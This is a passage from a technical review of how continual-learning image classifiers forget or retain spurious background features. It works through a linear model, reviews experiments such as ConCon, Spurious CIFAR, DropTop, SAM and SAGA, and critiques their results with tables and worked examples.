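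Other features also affect the bracket through the co-activations. Suppose asphalt predicts the new label, with a contribution of 0.4, but the head already relies on wheels with $\gamma = 1$, and the co-activation of wheels and asphalt is 0.4. The bracket is then 0.2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.1, and the asphalt vector shrinks just as it would if asphalt were uninformative. On Waterbirds this competition held back the bird, but it can also hold back the background.

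The transformer's tasks can illustrate this, with the hand-labelled background colours of CIFAR-10 as a proxy for surfaces. Asphalt probably remained informative in the second task, cats against automobiles, so its vector should have grown. In the third task, horses against birds, green backgrounds are common but barely help to predict the class, and grey ones are rare. With the head from the example, the bracket is about 0.075 for green and 0.023 for grey. Grass should therefore have faded during this task while asphalt changed less. In the last task, runways behind aeroplanes could have made asphalt useful again.

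By this reasoning, asphalt should have survived fairly well, but the average vector in the transformer's last layer faded. Either the reasoning is wrong or asphalt was an exception to that average.

### When the surface is absent

If a new task has no photographs with asphalt, the strength of asphalt is always zero. Its co-activations, contribution and update are then also zero, whatever the head's weights. In the model, a surface is therefore less prone to being forgotten if it disappears from the photographs than if it remains but stops being useful. Masip and colleagues call a surface's absence the best case for avoiding forgetting.

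Weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, removes this protection. At a rate of 0.01% per step, an unused vector would lose 63% of its length in 10,000 steps. Weight decay can't explain the fading in the transformer, though, because the researchers trained that network without it.

The protection also requires that training can adjust each feature vector separately, but features in a deeper network share weights. Suppose the first layer encodes asphalt as (1, 0) and sky as (0.6, 0.8), and the second layer's weights map these to new vectors. An update to those weights that moves the new sky vector by $d$ also moves the new asphalt vector by $0.6\,d$, even if no photograph contains asphalt. The factor 0.6 is the dot product of the two first-layer vectors.

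In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) derive the same kind of factor for language models. They trained a transformer on invented biographies and then only on new ones. Its recall of some old facts collapsed, although the new training never contradicted them. In a smaller model of this process, an input vector represents the person each fact is about, and all these vectors share a component. An update for a new person therefore also shifts the network's response to the old ones, in proportion to the dot product of their input vectors. The same should hold for surfaces that earlier layers encode in overlapping directions.

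### One head for all classes

As the previous section mentioned, a shared head also learns to give the old classes low scores for every new photograph. Under squared error the target for those scores is zero. Any asphalt behind an automobile still adds to the truck score, and training pushes the asphalt vector away from the truck weights to reduce it. Masip and colleagues derive this as an additional term in the update, summed over the old classes $c$:

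$$-\eta\sum_{c\ \text{old}}\Big(\sum_j \gamma_{j,c}\,\Sigma_{ij}\Big)\,w_c,$$

where $\gamma_{j,c}$ is the reliance of class $c$ on feature $j$.

If the truck weights are (0.6, 0), the term for trucks moves the asphalt vector by (−0.018, 0). Even when asphalt predicts the new label, the two updates add up to (−0.012, 0.012), which shortens the vector, so asphalt can fade even if it is useful in both tasks.

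With cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, this pressure depends on the probability the network gives to the old class. A network that has learned only dogs and trucks would probably give an automobile on asphalt a high probability of being a truck, so the pressure would be strong at first and weaken once the network classified automobiles confidently. Masip and colleagues therefore expect cross-entropy to cause milder forgetting than squared error if the classes are easy enough to separate. This may partly explain why feature vectors faded less sharply in their transformer with a shared head, although they did not test the loss separately in that comparison.

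### Fading, overlap and misalignment

A change in a feature vector can make the feature harder for any head to recover, or it can leave the information intact and only change how the existing head reads it. Allocated capacity, described in the previous section, measures how cleanly a head could recover the feature. It falls when the vector turns towards other feature vectors, or when a vector that already overlaps with others shrinks. In the second case, called misalignment, the existing head no longer gives the feature the weight it used to.

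Consider a head with weights (0.6, 0.5) and a layer that encodes only asphalt and wheels:

| Change | Asphalt vector | Wheels vector | Capacity, asphalt | Capacity, wheels | Reliance on asphalt | Reliance on wheels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Asphalt turns towards wheels | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1) | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.5 |
| Asphalt fades | (0.5, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
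| Asphalt turns and fades | (0.4, 0.3) | (0, 1) | 0.41 | 0.92 | 0.39 | 0.5 |
| Both turn by 90 degrees | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.6 |

In the last row, the layer encodes both features as cleanly as before, but the old head lowers the truck score when wheels are present. A new head with weights (−0.5, 0.6) would restore the original scores exactly. In the third row, doubling the first weight would do the same.

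A linear readout can recover a feature perfectly unless its vector is a linear combination of the others. Masip and colleagues treat lost capacity as damage that later layers can't repair, but their requirement that the vector be perpendicular to all the others is too strict. In the second row of the table, the vectors overlap, yet the weights (1.25, 0) give exactly the strength of asphalt and ignore wheels. Low capacity is a real limit for a linear head when the vector is a combination of the others, as it usually is when a layer encodes many more features than it has neurons. Otherwise, low capacity mainly means that the readout needs larger weights, which amplify noise.

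### Experiments with the model

Masip and colleagues tested the model, using a layer of 20 neurons, on artificial data with 80 features. Each input was a list of feature strengths, which were zero 90% of the time and otherwise random numbers between 0 and 1. They trained the model on five regression tasks in sequence, in which it predicted numbers rather than classes. Each task had 100,000 examples and five heads, and they averaged the results over five random seeds.

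They varied how many features were active in several tasks and how well the contributions of those features agreed between tasks. Forgetting is the share of the original performance on earlier tasks that the model loses by the end, so 1 would be a complete loss. When the tasks had no active features in common, it was close to zero. When all features were active in all tasks, it depended on the contributions:

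| Contributions of the features in later tasks | Forgetting |
|---|---|
| Same as before | 0.21 |
| Uninformative | 0.36 |
| Opposite | 0.33 |

The uninformative case is the worst for the feature, although the formula gives it a smaller first update than the conflicting case. Masip and colleagues suggest that this is because keeping such a feature readable does not help the network with the new task. In the worked example, too, only the uninformative vector ended up shorter than it began. Their measurements are consistent with this, since the feature vectors became about 44% longer both in the conflicting case and when the contributions stayed the same. Their optimiser, Adam, may also matter because it scales each step by the recent size of the gradient, so a small gradient can move a vector almost as far as a large one.

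The difference between 0.36 and 0.33 is small, however, and the difference between 0.33 and 0.21 is harder to explain. If new heads start from random weights, reversing every contribution at once should cause no more forgetting than keeping them all. So either the conflicting tasks must have differed in more than the overall sign, or the new heads did not start from random weights.

The forgetting of 0.21 is also not a loss of information, since newly trained linear probes showed almost no forgetting when the contributions stayed the same. The old heads gave wrong answers because the vectors had grown, which made the heads read every feature too strongly. This is an error in a regression, but a classifier that picks the class with the highest score would give the same answer if all its scores grew by the same factor. A classifier may therefore forget less than 0.21 suggests when the new task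 has the same useful backgrounds.

In the conflicting case, forgetting measured by probing was 0.16, about half of that measured with the old heads. Part of the loss was real, even though the vectors had become longer. Masip and colleagues attribute this loss to how the features share the 20 neurons. A head can tolerate overlapping vectors if their interference cancels out, but a new task may rearrange the vectors so that the interference no longer cancels.

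Adding heads increased forgetting when all the features were active in every task. A head's updates don't change a feature vector that is perpendicular to the head's weights, as long as those weights stay fixed. With 20 neurons and one head, 19 dimensions are perpendicular to the weights. With five heads, at least 15 dimensions are perpendicular to all the heads' weights, and all the unused features have to be pushed into those dimensions.

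This crowding should matter less in the transformer's last layer, which had 128 activations and only two weight vectors per task. The middle layers are a better test because each block contains a small network whose 256 neurons all take input from the same 128 activations, which may leave no dimension unused. If adding weight vectors that read the same activations always did more damage, the middle layers should have lost capacity, but they gained it. The prediction about heads therefore doesn't directly apply to internal layers.

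Extra linear layers also made forgetting worse. When all features were active in every task, added depth removed nearly all of the old features' capacity. When the tasks had no features in common, the vectors grew and kept most of their capacity, but the old heads still decoded them incorrectly. This fits the example of asphalt and sky, where shared weights move the vector of an absent feature. Masip and colleagues conjecture that depth makes vectors fade rather than turn, because all layers must change together to preserve a vector's direction, while a change in any one layer can shorten it.

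### How much is hidden rather than lost

Outside the toy model, Filus, Corizzo and colleagues looked for features that seem to disappear but can still be recovered (*Lost or Hidden?*, 2026). They trained a ResNet-18 on sequences of tasks from CIFAR-10 and from tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. After a task, they trained a sparse autoencoder on the network's activations and froze it. Once the network had learned further tasks, they ran the old task's photographs through the network again and used the frozen autoencoder to see which latents were still active.

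Many latents had become inactive, especially after ordinary training without any method to prevent forgetting. Fitting a linear map from the network's new activations back to its old ones reactivated a large share of them. On the two-task tiny-ImageNet sequence, almost none stayed missing when the network had trained with Learning without Forgetting, a method that penalises changes in the network's earlier outputs. Across ten tasks, the map still recovered many of the missing latents, but more went missing as tasks accumulated, and recovery gradually became harder.

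This is compatible with the finding that fading, rather than misalignment, explains most of the transformer's forgetting, if the vectors faded without becoming too weak to amplify. A linear map can lengthen a faded vector as easily as it can rotate a misaligned one back. Fitting the map requires photographs from the old task, so a network that has only the new ones can't recover the information this way. The researchers also use a lenient standard for decodability, counting a latent that doesn't return as decodable if a classifier predicts its presence with any success at all.

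### Other models of forgetting

Li, Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks*, reached a similar conclusion with a nonlinear network. In their multi-view data model, an image contains several features that can each indicate the label. Gradient descent tends to learn the feature with the strongest signal, even if it is less reliable, and may never learn a weaker but more stable one. During a later task, the network discards features unrelated to the new labels. Masip and colleagues describe the damaging case as one where a feature from the first task reappears strongly in the second but is unrelated to the label.

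This analysis suggests why a classifier of dogs and trucks can lose so much accuracy when it loses a background feature. A network that learned asphalt instead of wheels has no feature left for recognizing trucks once asphalt fades. The features in this analysis are all perpendicular to one another, so an uninformative feature can be destroyed without any superposition.

It is less certain whether opposite or uninformative signals do more damage. Wan, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Forgetting of (Replay-based) Continual Learning via Feature Learning*, also analysed a two-layer convolutional network, but they found that the angle between the two tasks' signals determines the damage. Masip and colleagues report that opposite signals are the most harmful in that analysis, whereas uninformative signals were slightly worse in the feature-reader model. The two models differ in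 their networks and data, so either order may be right for a given classifier.

A surface that keeps appearing can also do harm when the network trains again on old photographs. *Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning* (2026), which also uses a multi-view model, finds that a network can forget even when it has all the old data, if the accumulated noise from later tasks outweighs the signal from earlier ones. With enough signal, replay can recover even a task that the network learned poorly at first.

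*Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting* keeps the known features but uses a nonlinear encoder. Its 50 features pass through a fixed random network, which turns them into 2,000 numbers, and a trainable encoder compresses these to as few as five or nine. Each task uses its own set of features, and the network rehearses some old examples. To find a feature's vector, the researchers activated that feature alone and recorded the encoder's output. They tracked the vector's length $R_i$ and its superposition with the others,

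$$S_i = \sum_{j\neq i}\Big(\phi_j\cdot\frac{\phi_i}{\|\phi_i\|}\Big)^2,$$

and fitted an equation that predicts how fast the length changes.

Vectors that were both short and heavily overlapped lost the most length. Long vectors resisted even when they overlapped a lot, and recently learned features were more fragile than older ones. Overlap fell briefly at the start of each task and then rose again. These results agree closely with the idea of allocated capacity, because the definitions imply

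$$C_i = \frac{R_i^2}{R_i^2 + S_i}.$$

A short vector that overlaps heavily with others has low capacity. By this account, a network that relied strongly on asphalt in its first task might keep encoding it through several later tasks, while a weaker feature, such as a partly hidden wheel, would fade first.

The experiment doesn't directly test the asphalt case, where a surface stays in the photographs but changes its meaning, because no two tasks share a feature. The researchers also measured vector lengths rather than how accurately the network classified old examples. The fitted equation varied between runs, although they report that the direction of the main effects did not.

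### What depends on linearity and known features

A feature fades when it stays active but stops being informative, and this finding seems to depend least on the feature-reader model's assumptions. It holds in a linear model with overlapping vectors and in a nonlinear network with perpendicular ones. Whether conflicting labels are worse, how much depth matters, and how many heads a layer can support depend more on the details of the model.

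The errors caused by longer vectors depend on the model having no normalization. Transformers usually rescale their activations to a standard size just before the head, so the scores stay the same if all the vectors grow by the same factor. This rescaling can also reduce a vector's effect on the scores when its length stays the same but the others grow.

Normalization can even reverse forgetting. In the smaller model that Palit and colleagues built to explain the collapse, all the old internal vectors first moved in a common direction, which hid the old facts. As the network learned the new facts, this shared shift made them harder to predict, so training undid most of it. Recall of the old facts partly returned even though they never reappeared in training, then declined slowly as smaller changes to individual facts built up. Without normalization, the shared shift stayed and the collapse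 was permanent. The reversal also required the new answers to be concentrated in one part of the vocabulary. It is unknown whether a background feature in an image classifier can return in this way. The transformer study would have missed such a return within a task because it compared the network's features only at the end of each task.

The linear model also assumes that what each feature responds to stays the same. In a real network, training on horses and birds could turn an asphalt detector into a detector of any flat grey area. Its vector might keep the same length and direction, and the old head might rely on it as much as before, but dogs in front of grey walls would now get higher truck scores. The model's three kinds of damage don't include this case. Some features also don't fit a single direction. Researchers have found that language models encode the days of the week in several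 dimensions, and Masip and colleagues question whether a feature remains linear while it fades.

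## Spurious CIFAR and ConCon: confounders that change from task to task

The asphalt and grass in the transformer experiment were already in the photographs. When researchers instead add a cue to the images, they know exactly when it predicts the label, and they can remove it at test time to measure how much accuracy depended on it.

### A coloured square in every image

Lesort (2022), in *Continual Feature Selection*, regrouped CIFAR-10 into two classes, one of means of transport (aeroplanes, cars, ships, trucks and horses) and one of birds, cats, deer, dogs and frogs. Lesort painted a 2-by-2-pixel square at a random place in the training images, using one colour for each class. All ten tasks used the same photographs and classes, but each task had a new pair of colours. The test images had no squares.

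If the coloured square is red for transport and blue for animals in the first task, its four pixels are enough to label every image. In the next task the squares might be green and yellow, so the old colour rule is useless, but wheels and legs still distinguish the two classes. A good learner would eventually stop using the squares.

When all the images in a single task had squares, a network scored almost perfectly on test images with squares and close to chance on images without them. Over ten tasks, its accuracy on images without squares was very unstable. The network sometimes reached a good solution and soon lost it, so Lesort reported the average of the accuracies measured after each task instead of the final accuracy.

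The experiment compared seven methods. The two simplest were ordinary training on one task after another and replay, which adds stored images from earlier tasks to the training data, here 100 per class. The other five come from research on classifiers that must work in unfamiliar environments. Group DRO and spectral decoupling appeared earlier, in the work on Waterbirds. IRM looks for features that relate to the label in the same way in every environment, and IB-IRM and IB-ERM limit how much information the network keeps. All five normally need several environments at once, so Lesort used the replayed images as the older environments.

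When every training image had a square, IB-ERM, spectral decoupling and group DRO beat replay and ordinary training, while IRM and IB-IRM did poorly. The methods still averaged below 70% accuracy, compared with 96.73% for a network trained without squares and 50% for guessing. When at most 75% of the images had a square, ordinary training and replay did best, even though Lesort had used about 100 runs to tune each of the five specialised methods.

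The result at 75% is only partly reassuring, because a quarter of the images, about 12,500 per task, had no square, so the network had to learn to recognise the object to classify them. In Waterbirds, the exceptions make up only 5% of the images, and their backgrounds point to the wrong class. The images without squares contain no such misleading cue.

Starting from a network pretrained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, largely solved the problem. But a coloured square is pure noise, so pretraining doesn't teach a network to encode it. Grass helps to recognise many kinds of animal, so pretraining probably strengthens a network's encoding of it. Lesort draws the same distinction between cues that are irrelevant to all classes and cues that a network can't simply ignore, because they mislead about some classes but help with others.

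### Features that work only within one task

A cue can also mislead without anyone adding it to the images, because a continual learner has only part of the data at any time. Lesort calls a feature locally spurious if it predicts the label within one task but not across all the classes in the sequence. Asphalt separates trucks from dogs in the transformer's first task, but it can't separate trucks from the automobiles in the second. Wheels are also locally spurious by this definition, although they are a core feature of a truck.

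To measure the damage, Lesort split CIFAR-10 and three datasets of birds, flowers and pets into five tasks each. Each task got its own linear head, trained on activations from a frozen pretrained network. The heads stayed fixed after training, so the network could not forget earlier tasks. Lesort then tested the same heads in two ways, once choosing only among the classes of the correct task and once choosing among all the classes.

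Accuracy was much lower in the second test, partly because choosing among ten classes is harder than choosing between two. To estimate how much of the loss this caused, Lesort used a classifier that assigns each image to the class with the nearest average activation. It uses the same activations but does not select features, and its accuracy fell far less. A head that ignores the lengths of its weight vectors lost about as much accuracy as the ordinary one, so a mismatch of scale between heads does not explain the extra loss.

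Lesort concludes that the heads had selected features that worked only within their own tasks, and that researchers may mistake this loss for forgetting. But a truck head that relied only on wheels would also give high scores to automobiles, because it had never been trained on any. The test can't distinguish heads that used the background from heads that used the object but hadn't been trained on the right comparisons.

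Replay provides those comparisons, and Lesort recommends it because it approximates training on all the data at once. He also notes that it needs more resources as the number of tasks grows.

### One rule and three confounders

Busch and colleagues tested the limits of replay with ConCon, a dataset of computer-rendered scenes. It is based on CLEVR, a set of pictures of simple solid shapes. Every scene has four objects, each a large or small cube, sphere or cylinder, made of metal or rubber, in one of eight colours. In every task, an image is positive if it contains both a sphere and a small cube.

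The three tasks differ only in their confounders, which are a blue object in the first, a metal object in the second and a large object in the third. Each confounder appears in every positive image of its task and in no negative one. Each task has 6,000 training images, half of them positive. An additional test set follows the true rule without any confounder.

ConCon comes in two versions. In the disjoint version, a confounder never appears outside its own task. In the strict version, it can also appear by chance in both positive and negative images from other tasks. The strict version is closer to the case of asphalt and grass, where a surface still appears in the photographs after it no longer predicts the label.

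The difference between the versions determines what a network could learn even with all the data. Each image either satisfies the true rule or does not, and contains none, one, two or three of the confounders. The table lists the training label for each combination. A dash marks a combination that never occurs in training.

| Confounders in the image | Strict, rule satisfied | Strict, rule not satisfied | Disjoint, rule satisfied | Disjoint, rule not satisfied |
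|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | negative | – | negative |
| One | positive | negative | positive | – |
| Two | positive | negative | – | – |
| Three | positive | – | – | – |

In the disjoint version, the rule "positive if any confounder is present" fits every training image. It is useless on the unconfounded test images because almost all of them contain at least one metal or large object. In the strict version, the rule fails because many negative images contain one or two confounders.

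The true rule fits the strict version, but so does "positive if the true rule holds or all three confounders are present." If object properties are independent, this second rule would misclassify roughly a third of the unconfounded negative images. Busch and colleagues expect a network to learn the true rule rather than an alternative, because every alternative must contain the true rule plus something more.

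### The same data in a different order

The researchers trained a ResNet-18 from scratch in several ways, each with five random seeds:

- Joint training uses the images of all three tasks at once.
- Cumulative training starts with task 1, continues with tasks 1 and 2, and ends with all three. It amounts to replay with unlimited memory.
- Shuffled training has the same three stages, but distributes the images among them at random, so that no stage has a confounder of its own.
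- Ordinary replay keeps 100 earlier images.
- Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) stores no images and penalises changes to weights that were important for earlier tasks.
- Progressive networks add a new subnetwork and head for each task and leave the old ones untouched.

The table gives the accuracy after the last task, first on test images from task 1 and then on the unconfounded images.

| Training | Disjoint, task 1 | Disjoint, unconfounded | Strict, task 1 | Strict, unconfounded |
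|---|---|---|---|---|
| One task after another | 50.0% | 48.1% | 49.1% | 50.0% |
| EWC | 50.1% | 47.7% | 49.1% | 50.0% |
| Replay, 100 images | 100.0% | 50.1% | 54.6% | 51.0% |
| Progressive networks | 100.0% | 47.9% | 100.0% | 49.2% |
| Cumulative | 100.0% | 49.9% | 85.9% | 72.6% |
| Shuffled | 100.0% | 50.0% | 95.2% | 89.5% |
| Joint | 100.0% | 50.0% | 98.2% | 95.7% |

On the disjoint version, replay and progressive networks completely prevented forgetting, but the network still did no better than guessing once the confounders were uninformative. Joint training also failed, so the order of the tasks didn't cause the failure. Separate accuracies on positive and negative images support the idea that the networks had learned to detect any of the confounders. After the second and third tasks, most methods labelled nearly all unconfounded images positive.

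In the strict version, joint training reached 95.7% on the unconfounded images, close to the 97.0% of a network trained directly on unconfounded images. Cumulative training ended on the same data but reached only 72.6%. Busch and colleagues call this insidious continual confounding, because each task is confounded on its own and the true rule can be learned from all the data together, but a network that receives the tasks in sequence still fails to learn it.

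The shuffled setup, which trains in stages without changing confounders, scored about 6 points lower than joint training. Aligning the confounders with the stages lowered the score by another 17 points. The cumulative results varied considerably between seeds, with a standard deviation of 5.8 points, but that is small next to the total gap of 23 points.

Overfitting may explain why the starting point matters so much even though the final data are the same. After the last stage, the cumulative network classified 99.7% of its training images correctly but did noticeably worse on new images from the same three tasks, so it had fitted the training images without learning a rule that carried over. This resembles the memorised exceptions in Waterbirds. If a network already relies on blue objects, memorising the images that contradict this may be easier than learning to detect spheres and small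 cubes. Busch and colleagues confirm the overfitting but leave its cause open.

The second model uses a component pretrained on CLEVR to list the properties of each object, and training on ConCon changes only the part that combines these properties into an answer. On the strict version, its accuracy was nearly the same with cumulative training (69.9%) as with joint training (70.8%). This similarity suggests that the damage in the ResNet-18 is to the visual features it learns during the first task. The evidence is weak, however, because the second model reached only 80.3% even when trained on unconfounded images, so it had less accuracy to lose.

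The failure of ordinary replay is easier to explain. Blue objects appear at random in the second task, so according to the update equation from the previous section, the network should stop relying on them. It did, but it began relying on metal objects instead, and 100 stored images were too few to make it learn a feature that worked in both tasks.

### A version with photographs

Rendered shapes look little like lawns and roads, so the later version of the paper adds two experiments with ImageNet photographs. In the smaller one, a ResNet-18 learned to classify arctic foxes and jellyfish, then broccoli and snowmobiles, then tiger sharks and tree frogs. Each class's photographs are mostly white, blue or green. Joint training reached 91.7% accuracy and cumulative training 89.3%.

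The larger experiment used 24 ImageNet classes in three tasks. Each task pairs a group of four-legged animals with a group of other things, and the groups in a pair mostly differ in colour:

| Task | Four-legged | Not four-legged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | white (polar bear, arctic fox) | blue (jellyfish, blue shark) |
| 2 | green (lion, deer) | white (snowmobile, sailboat) |
| 3 | blue (hippo, beaver) | other colours (eagle, mushroom) |

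Lions aren't green and hippos aren't blue, so the colour in these two groups must come mostly from vegetation and water, which makes the experiment partly a test of natural backgrounds. Joint training scored 5.6 points higher than cumulative training, averaged over the three tasks. Busch and colleagues suggest that the network first learns a simple rule, based on colour, legs or something else, and has trouble replacing it.

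These two experiments can't confirm that, because neither has a shuffled control. On ConCon, training in stages led to a drop of about 6 points by itself, so gaps of 2.4 and 5.6 points could arise in the same way even if the colours had no effect. The researchers also didn't test the networks on lions away from grass, which would have shown whether the networks used the background at all.

### Bias that passes between tasks

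Every task in ConCon has a confounder. In *Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlation*, Lee, Jung and Moon (2023) studied the simpler question of how one confounded task affects a clean one learned before or after it. They trained networks on pairs of tasks and added a cue of adjustable strength to one task in each pair.

The experiments used three kinds of cue. In a version of CIFAR-100, half the classes appeared mostly in colour and the other half mostly in greyscale. In CelebA portraits, the network classified people as young or not, with gender as the confounder. The third cue came from an existing flaw in ImageNet, where many photographs of cartons carry a watermark. Networks therefore tend to classify other pictures as cartons when a watermark is added.

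For the first and third datasets, the researchers could switch the cue in a test image and leave the rest alone. They took the images that the network classified correctly and computed the share that it got wrong after the switch:

$$\text{bias} = \frac{\text{correct images that become wrong when the cue is switched}}{\text{correct images}}$$

If a network classifies 80 images correctly and gets 20 of them wrong when the colour is removed, the bias is 25%. A person's gender can't be switched as cleanly in a photograph, so the bias on portraits was measured by comparing accuracy on men and women within each class.

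One experiment tested whether bias passes forward by varying the strength of the cue in the first task and keeping the second task clean. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the network relied more on the cue in the second task if the first had been biased, even with ordinary training, which does nothing to preserve old knowledge. On the portraits, ordinary training removed the effect, so networks seem to forget some kinds of bias more easily than others.

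The methods that reduce forgetting mostly made the transfer of bias worse. Lee and colleagues ran each method at several settings, from those that mainly preserve old knowledge to those that mainly favour learning the new task. Settings that preserved more old knowledge carried more of the old bias into the new task. This is the most direct evidence that methods that protect old features can also protect confounders.

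Without protection against forgetting, a network can carry bias from a later task back to an earlier one. When the first task was clean and the second biased, the new bias affected the network's answers on the first task. This backward transfer was largest with ordinary training and smallest when the researchers froze the network. PackNet, which reserves separate weights for each task, allows no backward transfer because its predictions for old tasks never change. So no balance between preserving old knowledge and learning new tasks prevents both forward and backward transfer of bias, unless the researcher also addresses the spurious cue.

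Backward transfer did not appear on ImageNet, where one head covered all the classes. The researchers attribute this to a common problem with shared heads, which tend to assign images from earlier tasks to the newest classes. This may have hidden any effect of the watermark.

They also report that bias accumulates over longer sequences. Their proposed remedy, BGS, is similar to last-layer retraining. It keeps a small memory in which all combinations of class and cue are equally common, and uses it to retrain the last layer after the final task. In their experiments, BGS reduced bias with at most a slight loss of accuracy.

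When Busch and colleagues ran BGS on ConCon with a memory of 100 images, it scored 49.5% on the unconfounded images of the strict version, no better than guessing. No ConCon task has exceptions to its own confounder, so BGS had none to store while the network learned that task. The network may also never have encoded spheres and small cubes well enough for a new last layer to use them, whereas the Waterbirds networks had already learned about birds from ImageNet.

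### Suppressing a cue that nobody has named

*Adaptive Shortcut Debiasing for Online Continual Learning* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) introduced DropTop, a method that, unlike balancing a memory, doesn't require knowing the cue. It was developed for online learning, where the network trains on each image once unless it keeps a copy in a small memory.

DropTop assumes that networks respond most strongly to the features that are easiest to learn, and that these are often shortcuts. It works in three steps:

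1. Multiply the activations of the first and last layers position by position, then average over channels. The last layer indicates which regions matter for the answer, and the first layer adds sharp outlines.
2. Set the activations of the first layer to zero in the regions with the highest values, so that the network has to learn from the rest of the image.
3. Every so often, compare how quickly the loss on stored images falls with a slightly larger and a slightly smaller share of dropped regions. If one is reliably better, move the share in that direction, separately for each class.

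The strongest response may come from the dog rather than the lawn. Step 3 is meant to deal with this by reducing the share when dropping regions removes useful information. But the stored images come from the training data, where the lawn predicts the label, so a lower loss doesn't prove that the dropped regions were shortcuts.

Kim and colleagues split ImageNet-9 into a sequence of tasks, trained models on the ordinary photographs, and also tested them with the backgrounds removed. The table gives accuracy averaged over the sequence. DualPrompt is a continual-learning method that builds on a pretrained vision transformer.

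| | Ordinary photographs | Background removed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | 46.1% | 32.8% | 13.3 |
| Replay with DropTop | 48.9% | 35.9% | 13.0 |
| DualPrompt | 96.1% | 90.8% | 5.3 |
| DualPrompt with DropTop | 97.5% | 93.5% | 4.0 |

The method improved accuracy in both tests. The researchers emphasise that the relative improvement is larger without backgrounds, reaching 10.4% for another replay method, MIR, whose accuracy rose 3.3 points, from 32.1% to 35.4%. But averaged over the five replay methods they tested with networks trained from scratch, the loss from removing the background only fell from 9.4 to 9.1 points. DropTop seems to make these networks better in general, and it reduces their dependence on the background only a little, if at all. The reduction is clearer for DualPrompt.

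In one example, activation maps show a network with plain replay relying more and more on the grass around a dog as training proceeds, while a network with DropTop gradually shifts to the dog's shape. Judging by the accuracy results, this example doesn't seem typical of every image. Dropping random regions gave an accuracy 1.8 points lower than DropTop on average over three datasets, so the choice of regions matters somewhat.

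*Selective Attention-based Modulation for Continual Learning* (Bellitto, Proietto Salanitri and colleagues, 2024) introduces SAM, a method that adds a second network to predict which parts of a picture would attract a person's gaze. At five points in the classifier, SAM multiplies the classifier's activations by the corresponding activations of the gaze network. The classification loss doesn't change the gaze network, whose predictions stayed accurate and even improved slightly over successive tasks.

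One experiment tested SAM against a planted cue, using ten ImageNet classes split into five tasks. Every training image was brightened by an amount that depended on its class, in multiples of 5 on a scale from 0 to 255. The test images kept their original brightness.

| | One head for all classes | Separate head per task |
|---|---|---|
| Replay method, original images | 50.1% | 86.8% |
| Replay method, brightened images | 28.5% | 74.4% |
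| Same method with SAM, brightened images | 44.1% | 83.0% |

With a shared head, the cue lowered accuracy by 21.6 points, and SAM recovered 15.6 of them, or 72%. Bellitto and colleagues describe the loss as almost completely recovered, which overstates the result. Some of the gain is probably unrelated to the cue, because SAM also improved the same replay method by about 7 to 9 points on unaltered images from a hundred ImageNet classes. Testing SAM on the original images of the ten classes would help separate the two effects, but that comparison is missing.

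A brightness shift is also an odd stand-in for a background because it covers the object as well as the surroundings, so looking only at the object wouldn't avoid it. A gaze network should be more useful against grass and asphalt, which rarely attract a viewer's attention, but this experiment doesn't test that.

### What a method against forgetting preserves

Lesort argues that EWC and similar methods must backfire when a network has solved a task using a confounder, because they treat the weights that detect the confounder as important and preserve them. The same argument applies to any method that tries to keep the loss on old images from rising, since a network may have to do worse on those images for a while before it learns a better rule.

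Lesort didn't test this argument. The EWC results on ConCon can't test it either, because EWC failed to preserve performance even on the old tasks. Progressive networks illustrate it better because, on the strict version of ConCon, they forgot nothing, a perfect result by the usual measure, but still did no better than guessing on unconfounded images.

The October 2026 paper *Sparse Autoencoders Can Induce Local Geometry for Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting* raises the question again for methods that protect features instead of weights. Its method, SAGA, trains a small sparse autoencoder after each task on the activations of stored images. For every stored image, it then works out which directions in activation space would change the autoencoder's latents most. During later tasks it penalises movement along those directions. If $\delta$ is how far the image's activation has moved since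 the task ended, the penalty is, apart from a constant factor,

$$\sum_{k=1}^{r} \sigma_k^2\,(v_k\cdot\delta)^2,$$

where $v_1,\dots,v_r$ are the most sensitive directions and $\sigma_k$ measures the sensitivity along each. The network is free to change in all other directions. SAGA also replays the stored images with their labels.

On pretrained vision transformers with a shared head, SAGA had higher accuracy than four standard alternatives on all three datasets:

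| | SAGA | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 76.0% | 63.9% |
| CUB-200 (bird species) | 73.7% | 68.9% |
| ImageNet-R (drawings, paintings and other renditions) | 61.6% | 58.4% |

The comparison isn't quite fair, because SAGA keeps an extra set of images and activations after every task, while the alternatives have a fixed memory. With networks trained from scratch, at least one alternative was more accurate than SAGA on both datasets.

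None of these experiments planted a confounder or changed the backgrounds at test time. The claim that SAGA would preserve asphalt is therefore an inference, though a natural one. The autoencoder trains without labels, so its training doesn't separate background features such as a road from object features such as a wheel. If a photograph activates an asphalt latent and a wheel latent, and the autoencoder is equally sensitive to both, then moving the activation one unit along either direction incurs the same penalty.

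A method that preserved the background would probably also gain accuracy on benchmarks such as CUB-200, from which Waterbirds takes its birds. In the original CUB-200 photographs, seabirds tend to have water behind them in the test set too.

The inference is weaker because random directions did almost as well as the autoencoder's on ImageNet-R, with 61.1% accuracy against 61.4%. On CUB-200 the difference was about two points, and on CIFAR-100 the directions that the classifier's own weights used most did better than the autoencoder's. Much of SAGA's benefit may thus come from holding the old activations roughly in place, with only a modest contribution from the features the autoencoder selected. SAGA could still preserve a confounder along with everything else.

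A more selective method could leave the confounder unprotected. The paper cites work on language models by Ning and colleagues, who protect only selected latents during later training. Someone could exclude an asphalt latent in an image classifier from protection in the same way, if they had identified it and it really contained only asphalt. The design that Lee and colleagues used would be suitable for testing this, by training first on trucks that mostly stand on asphalt, then on a task where asphalt is uninformative, with and without protection for the asphalt latent, and comparing how often swapping the background changes the answer.
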